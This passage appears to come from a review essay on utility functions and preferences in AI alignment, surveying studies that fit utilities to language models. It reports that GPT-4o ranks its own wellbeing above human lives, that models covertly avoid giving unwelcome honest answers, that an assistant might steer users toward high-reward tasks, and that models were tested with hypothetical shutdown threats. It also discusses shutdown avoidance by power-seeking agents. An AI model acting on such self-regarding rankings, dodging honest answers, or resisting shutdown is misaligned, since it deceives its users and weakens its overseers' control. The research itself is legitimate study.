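It also matters whose welfare the utility function includes. If the spare battery was keeping a ventilator running, a drone that counted everyone's welfare would have a reason to leave it alone, but a drone that counted only its own deliveries would not. Parkes gives a similar example of a self-driving car told to reach the city as fast as possible, which might run red lights after working out its chances of getting caught. The mistake was leaving other people out of the car's objective, which would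 be just as dangerous if the car were rushing a patient to hospital.

The argument has limits. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that the formal results about seeking power apply to a wide range of utility functions with no time limit, and that an agent avoids shutdown only if it knows that shutdown is possible. A program that looks for a proof and stops when its time runs out has no reason to gain control of anything, and may not represent the world outside the problem. The danger comes from the scope of an agent's goals and knowledge, so a self-regarding agent with narrow enough goals could be quite safe.

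### The case against designing with preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI researchers have taken too much from economics, even when they leave out the assumption of selfishness. They call the usual approach "preferentist". Researchers who follow it model people as roughly maximising utility, treat expected utility as the standard of rationality, and try to make AI systems satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

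Researchers often infer those preferences with a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which allows for random mistakes. The probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) ∝ e^(β × EU(c))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose coffee has a utility of 1 and tea has a utility of 0. If β = 0, the person chooses at random. If β = 1, they choose coffee about 73% of the time, and if β = 3, about 95%.

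People also make systematic mistakes, which the formula leaves out. If researchers try to learn those mistakes from the same choices, they can't rule out some absurd explanations. For example, a person with β = −1 who assigns −1 to coffee and 0 to tea dislikes coffee and tends to pick what they dislike. This person also chooses coffee 73% of the time, because the two minus signs cancel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people's errors come from a sensible use of limited time and attention, which would favour the ordinary explanation that the person likes coffee.

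They also object to assuming that preferences are complete and fit on a single scale. For example, a person may be unable to rank staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty against moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. An AI system that had to give each option a number might steer the person towards one before they had made up their mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would model this choice in three steps. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. Some pairs of options may remain unranked.

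Scoring all tasks on a single scale can give an AI assistant a reason to influence which tasks it gets, even if its reward depends on the task. Suppose it earns 9 points for formatting a document and 4 for fixing a program, and maximises its total. It would then gain by persuading its user to ask for more formatting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant that has preferences about how to do each task but none about which tasks it gets. They admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale.

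Preferences also change. When someone's preferences change because they learn something, an AI system could aim for what they would want if better informed. But preferences can change because people take up new ways of life or adapt to oppressive conditions, and then it is unclear which preferences the system should follow. A system that satisfies only present preferences may have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

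Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that rational choice theorists typically understand preferences as judgements about what is best for oneself alone. This is too strong, since many economists have allowed for altruists, but it fairly describes many economic models. This view of preferences fits the data used to train language models less well. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the people who rate a model's answers are mostly judging how well each answer follows the instructions, not what would be best for themselves or even best overall.

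They would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as that of a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. They argue that expected utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. They call the missing part "value rationality", after Weber, but they mean something closer to substantive rationality, since in Weber's sense even a fanatic can be value-rational.

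A designer could put a role's standards into a utility function by giving higher numbers to outcomes in which the system meets them. So this part of the proposal is compatible with maximising utility. The designer would base the numbers on an agreement about how assistants should behave instead of on what a user wants.

Later writers have mostly extended this criticism. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers usually fix the training signal when they collect the data, so the finished model keeps optimising for the preferences people had then. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat those preferences as if everyone shared them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) focuses more on the problem of AI systems shaping the preferences they observe. For example, a platform could learn which emotions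 keep people using it, encourage those emotions, and then count the extra use as satisfied preferences.

Two other papers develop the idea of agreed standards. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override a person's preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that, because an AI system can't negotiate before every decision, it should use methods that need fewer resources to approximate what the people affected would agree to.

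*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferentism but argues that negotiation is not a reliable replacement. Perfectly coherent preferences can still do a lot of damage to a society, it argues, and if the parties hold bad enough values, a fair procedure may endorse them. It proposes a minimum standard that isn't open to negotiation, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people actually have.

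## Do utilities fitted to language models predict what they work for?

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between outcomes and then fit a utility function to its answers, even though nobody wrote one into the model. The fitted utilities should predict other choices of the same kind even if they are only an index of preference. If they also measure something that motivates the model, they should predict how it behaves when its work could bring about an outcome it ranks highly. Researchers have tested both predictions since 2025, and the first has held up much better than the second.

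### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders, because some models favour one letter when they have no clear preference.

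A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose $500,000 has an average utility of 1.5, a kayak has 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5. The gap is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model should choose the money about 84% of the time. The researchers adjust the averages and variances until they fit the answers as well as possible, then check whether they predict choices left out of the fitting.

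Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured gaps in utility by asking about gambles. The gaps in a language model's fitted utilities depend instead on how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, so a good fit doesn't show that it maximises expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues tested that separately by including lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and comparing each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes.

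Larger models did better on all these tests. Their choices fitted a utility function more closely, and their utilities for lotteries were closer to the averages. The largest models had circular preferences over fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

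Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers calculated these exchange rates by fitting curves to the utilities of different quantities, and noted that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense" and that developers should try to control a model's utilities as well as its behaviour.

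These results are strong evidence that a utility function can be a good index of a large model's choices. The evidence for motives is weaker. A model's choices can be predicted from information in its internal activity, but that doesn't show that this information guides the model when it is doing something else. The museum question requires more than picking a letter, but the model still only has to name a painting.

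Mazeika and colleagues call GPT-4o selfish because of what it ranks highly, so they avoid the mistake of calling every maximiser selfish. But a model that ranks its own wellbeing highly in a questionnaire is selfish in the ordinary sense only if it also acts to protect that wellbeing.

### Do forced choices create the ranking?

A model with no preference will still give an answer if a questionnaire requires one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They asked the models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflicted. In some versions, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

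The models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time when the abstract questions allowed them. The remaining answers predicted the models' choices in the dilemmas much better. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation (1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated) rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

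So whether a model's stated values match its choices depends partly on which answers the researchers allow. This is a problem for any claim that a model has complete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues take confident answers as a sign of completeness. When a model picks "A" whichever outcome is listed first, they count this as indifference, which they show improves the utility function's fit. But a model that couldn't compare the two outcomes might answer the same way, like the person with no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming. Researchers could distinguish indifference from an inability to compare by improving one option slightly, such as by adding $100 for moving to Wyoming.

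Other details of the prompt seem to matter less. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typos and changed the labels, and the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same. But every variation of the prompt still forced the model to make a choice.

Models might also be copying preferences that they attribute to people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned that people had chosen 28 units of one currency, "Tenits", over 26 of another, "Tanas". Although the people may simply have wanted the larger number, the models strongly favoured options in Tenits. In its explanations, GPT-4o always treated the human choice as a preference for that currency.

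Copying could explain why a model's answers form a consistent ranking even if it doesn't want any of the outcomes. It would also fit Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have similar utilities, which they think is probably due to similar training data. But people also get many of their values from others, and they still act on them. To find out whether a model acts on its preferences, we need to look at what it does when something it ranks highly is at stake.

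### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran the most direct test of this. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. For each model, they fitted a separate utility function for each of four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people from different countries, and adopting various political policies.

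The functions predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices the researchers had left out of the fitting, and the worst of the 28 predicted 88.9%. The models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. DeepSeek V3.2 gave saving 60 humans a utility of 3.23 and saving one jellyfish a utility of −2.17. GLM-5.1 ranked saving one AI just below saving one cockroach, so not every model favoured AIs.

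The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate passages from Chinese into English. They told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its entry won. Each model did the same task twice, with prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came once from the top third of the model's ranking and once from the bottom third.

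Three other language models judged which piece of work was better, without knowing which outcome each piece was written for. They saw each pair in both orders and decided by majority vote. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome, or 8,400 in total. If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the piece written for the preferred outcome should have won more than half of the comparisons that had a winner.

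It won 51.2% of them, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The percentage also excludes ties, which the judges declared in more than half of the pairs, so any overall effect on quality was probably very small.

On its own, this could mean that the judges couldn't recognise better work or that the models couldn't produce it. The researchers therefore made several other comparisons with the same tasks and judges.

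| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version won (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Children's hospital, plus an appeal for maximum effort | Children's hospital | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
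| Harmful outcome | Competition with no stated outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Children's hospital | 48.6% (45.7–51.4) |

The appeal for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made essays about 17 words longer on average and deepened their arguments, while a preferred outcome added less than a third of a word. The harmful outcomes made the work worse, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals.

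The last row of the table helps rule out that the models were already doing their best. They did no better work for a highly ranked outcome than for a healthcare programme at a children's hospital, but they did much better work when the appeal was added to the hospital prompt.

If the preferred outcomes just weren't attractive enough, pairs with a larger gap in utility should have shown a larger effect. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rates didn't rise steadily with the gap, and the overall trend was too small to distinguish from zero. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't increase the effect either. On a separate set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no incentive.

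### Were the incentives too weak?

Zhou and Ackerman reasonably conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that a model's preferences work as incentives. Their fitted utilities represented the models' choices very well but failed to predict how well the models worked. A realist who thinks utility is strength of desire could expect a strong desire to affect effort at least sometimes, but someone who thinks utility only represents preference need not expect this.

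But the controls rule out insensitive judges more completely than they rule out weak incentives. The appeal for effort is an instruction, so it shows that the models can follow instructions, but none of the comparisons shows that any promised reward can make them work better. The models may not have believed that a sponsor would save anyone. The essay prompt also told them to "focus solely on the essay topic", which might have discouraged them from considering the reward, whereas the appeal for effort came after this instruction, at the end of the prompt.

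The harmful outcomes provide some evidence against this explanation, because the models did worse work when the sponsor would fund something bad enough. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping with such outcomes. The worse work could therefore be a learned reaction to harmful requests, similar to a partial refusal, rather than a sign that the models cared about the result.

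In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used threats against the model itself. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that number of points. In one version, choosing 3 would also bring a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, less computing power or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another, there was no penalty, but choosing 2 would earn the model free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at each level.

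We would expect a model that dislikes shutdown but wants points to take the 3 points when the threat is mild and give up a point when it is severe. The researchers judged that only five of the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward showed a meaningful, coherent trade-off, and they detected no trade-off in 26. They conclude that the models lack a unified set of preferences.

This counts against the idea that a single scale of desire covers everything a model says it wants or fears. But the prompt told the models that their goal was to maximise their points, so a model that always chose 3 may just have been following instructions. Always choosing 3 is also coherent in the decision theorist's sense, because it fits a utility function that gives points more weight than any of the penalties. The threats were also hypothetical, like the sponsor's money, and it is hard to say what a shutdown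 of severity 4 would be.

Fitted preferences can matter even if they don't make a model try harder. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman are right that an objectionable ranking isn't necessarily a dangerous goal, but it could still affect the advice a model gives. If a hospital asked a model with GPT-4o's exchange rates which patients to treat first, the model would be making the kind of choice that the fitted utilities predict, and its answers could be harmful even if it had no desire to favour anyone.

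Utilities fitted to one kind of choice can fail to predict even another kind of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to models' answers with their choices in the final round of several games, when they have no later moves to plan for. The fitted preferences were most consistently wrong about how much a model valued its own winnings, so judging a model's selfishness from its answers could lead to wrong predictions about how it would play. This limits the value of the utilities as an index, though the mismatch could also arise because a model understands the questions and the games differently.

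### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they picked, because a model can do a task it has chosen but can't check whether a sponsor keeps a promise. They call the resulting preferences "revealed", meaning only that they are stable dispositions to choose. This is close to Guala's view that a preference is a disposition, whatever causes it.

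In the first experiment, the models chose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one, which had twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order or converting temperatures. Others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. The models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when they would have to produce the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

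In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers also wrote some "leisure" questions based on essays the models had written when free to write anything. (Another model classed 84% of these essays as "contemplative", and common subjects included memory, attention and silence.) The models nearly always preferred the leisure questions to real people's questions.

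The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The size of this effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids telling people what they don't want to hear by answering a different question.

In the third experiment, which used realistic work assignments, the models tended to favour professional and technical jobs over jobs in real estate. The researchers stopped the models after a few hundred words, without telling them in advance.

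These experiments show that models have fairly stable dispositions about real tasks as well as imaginary outcomes. More capable models had fewer circular preferences between questions, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for outcomes. Weaker models were inconsistent partly because they favoured options in a particular position. When the researchers left out the models that did this most, the link between capability and consistency became weaker for questions and was no longer reliable for work assignments.

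It is harder to say whether the models *want* to avoid tedious work. Wang and colleagues compare their method to experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. But people have that reason only because they care what they receive. Similarly, having to sort 160 words gives a model a reason to choose honestly only if it minds sorting words, which is what we are trying to find out.

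Role-play is one rival explanation. A model that has learned from human writing how people talk about boring work might choose as a bored person would. Wang and colleagues reply that developers train models to play a helpful assistant, who shouldn't avoid tedious tasks. This is a good point, but the training may have left some human habits in the role. An even simpler possible explanation for the preference for leisure questions is that models choose the answer that comes most easily, since the researchers designed those questions to produce the kind of text that models already tend to write.

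The results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's because they concern a different kind of preference. Wang and colleagues studied preferences about what a model does itself, while Zhou and Ackerman studied preferences about distant events that the model would never observe. An office worker may volunteer for filing instead of answering the phone, but not file any faster when offered a say in which charity gets the company's donation. Similarly, a model could be disposed to choose some tasks over others without treating distant events as goals. Researchers could test whether such a disposition involves anything like a motive by checking whether models also do better work on the tasks they choose, or give something up to get them.

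### Answering for someone else

All these experiments are about a model's own choices, but a prompt can also ask what another person would choose, sometimes without making this clear. Gu, Wang and Han (*Alignment Revisited*, 2025) compared general questions with specific situations and found that small changes in the situation often reversed the choices of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also tested a Claude model but left it out because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

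In one case, GPT-4.1 said that people put looks before money when they choose a partner. When it was then told "You are Peter", it picked the more attractive of two women, and as "Kate" it picked the richer of two men. The first answer is a belief about people in general, and the other two are guesses about what particular characters would like, so we can't infer from them whom GPT-4.1 itself would like, if anyone. Gu and colleagues nevertheless treat the first answer as a stated preference and the last as a departure from it.

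Another of their examples is about the model's own moral views, but it doesn't clearly show an inconsistency either. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It said that a self-driving car should swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not to hit two instead of five. Someone can consistently accept sacrificing one person to save five but reject sacrificing two.

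Wang and colleagues add that the situations were hypothetical, so the model's choices had no consequences. The study is therefore better evidence that models respond to roles and details than that they fail to act on their preferences. It also gives a reason to be careful about asking a model why it chose something. GPT-4.1's explanation of Kate's choice cited compatibility and never mentioned gender, though the comparison was meant to test the effect of changing the character from a man to a woman.

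Sometimes a designer wants a language model to answer for someone else. A travel program might describe a client to the model and ask how much the client would pay for various flights. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers fit a single utility function measured in dollars. The tests covered flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three descriptions of a client's preferences for each.

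They asked for the same information in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that a client would pay at most $400 for a flight that costs $300, and at most $500 for another that costs $350. The first flight is worth $100 more to the client than its price, and the second $150 more. If we then ask how much the second flight's price could rise before the client stopped preferring it, the answer should be $50. If it is $20, no single set of dollar values fits all the model's answers.

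All six models failed the test, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation doesn't explain the failures. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The two ways of asking produced clearly opposite preferences in 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model.

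This is evidence against using a utility function even as an index of these judgements. It doesn't show whether the models have consistent preferences of their own. A travel agent who misjudges what a client wants may still know where to go on their own holiday. High scores on Mazeika and colleagues' tests also don't show that a model can represent someone else's preferences consistently.

The wording of the questions could explain much of the mismatch, because the disagreements were most common between the two types of question. The test also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the client, but for someone with a fixed budget, its value might reasonably vary. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether the clients themselves would have been more consistent. Even so, a program that uses these models may book a different flight for the same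 client depending on which question it asks.
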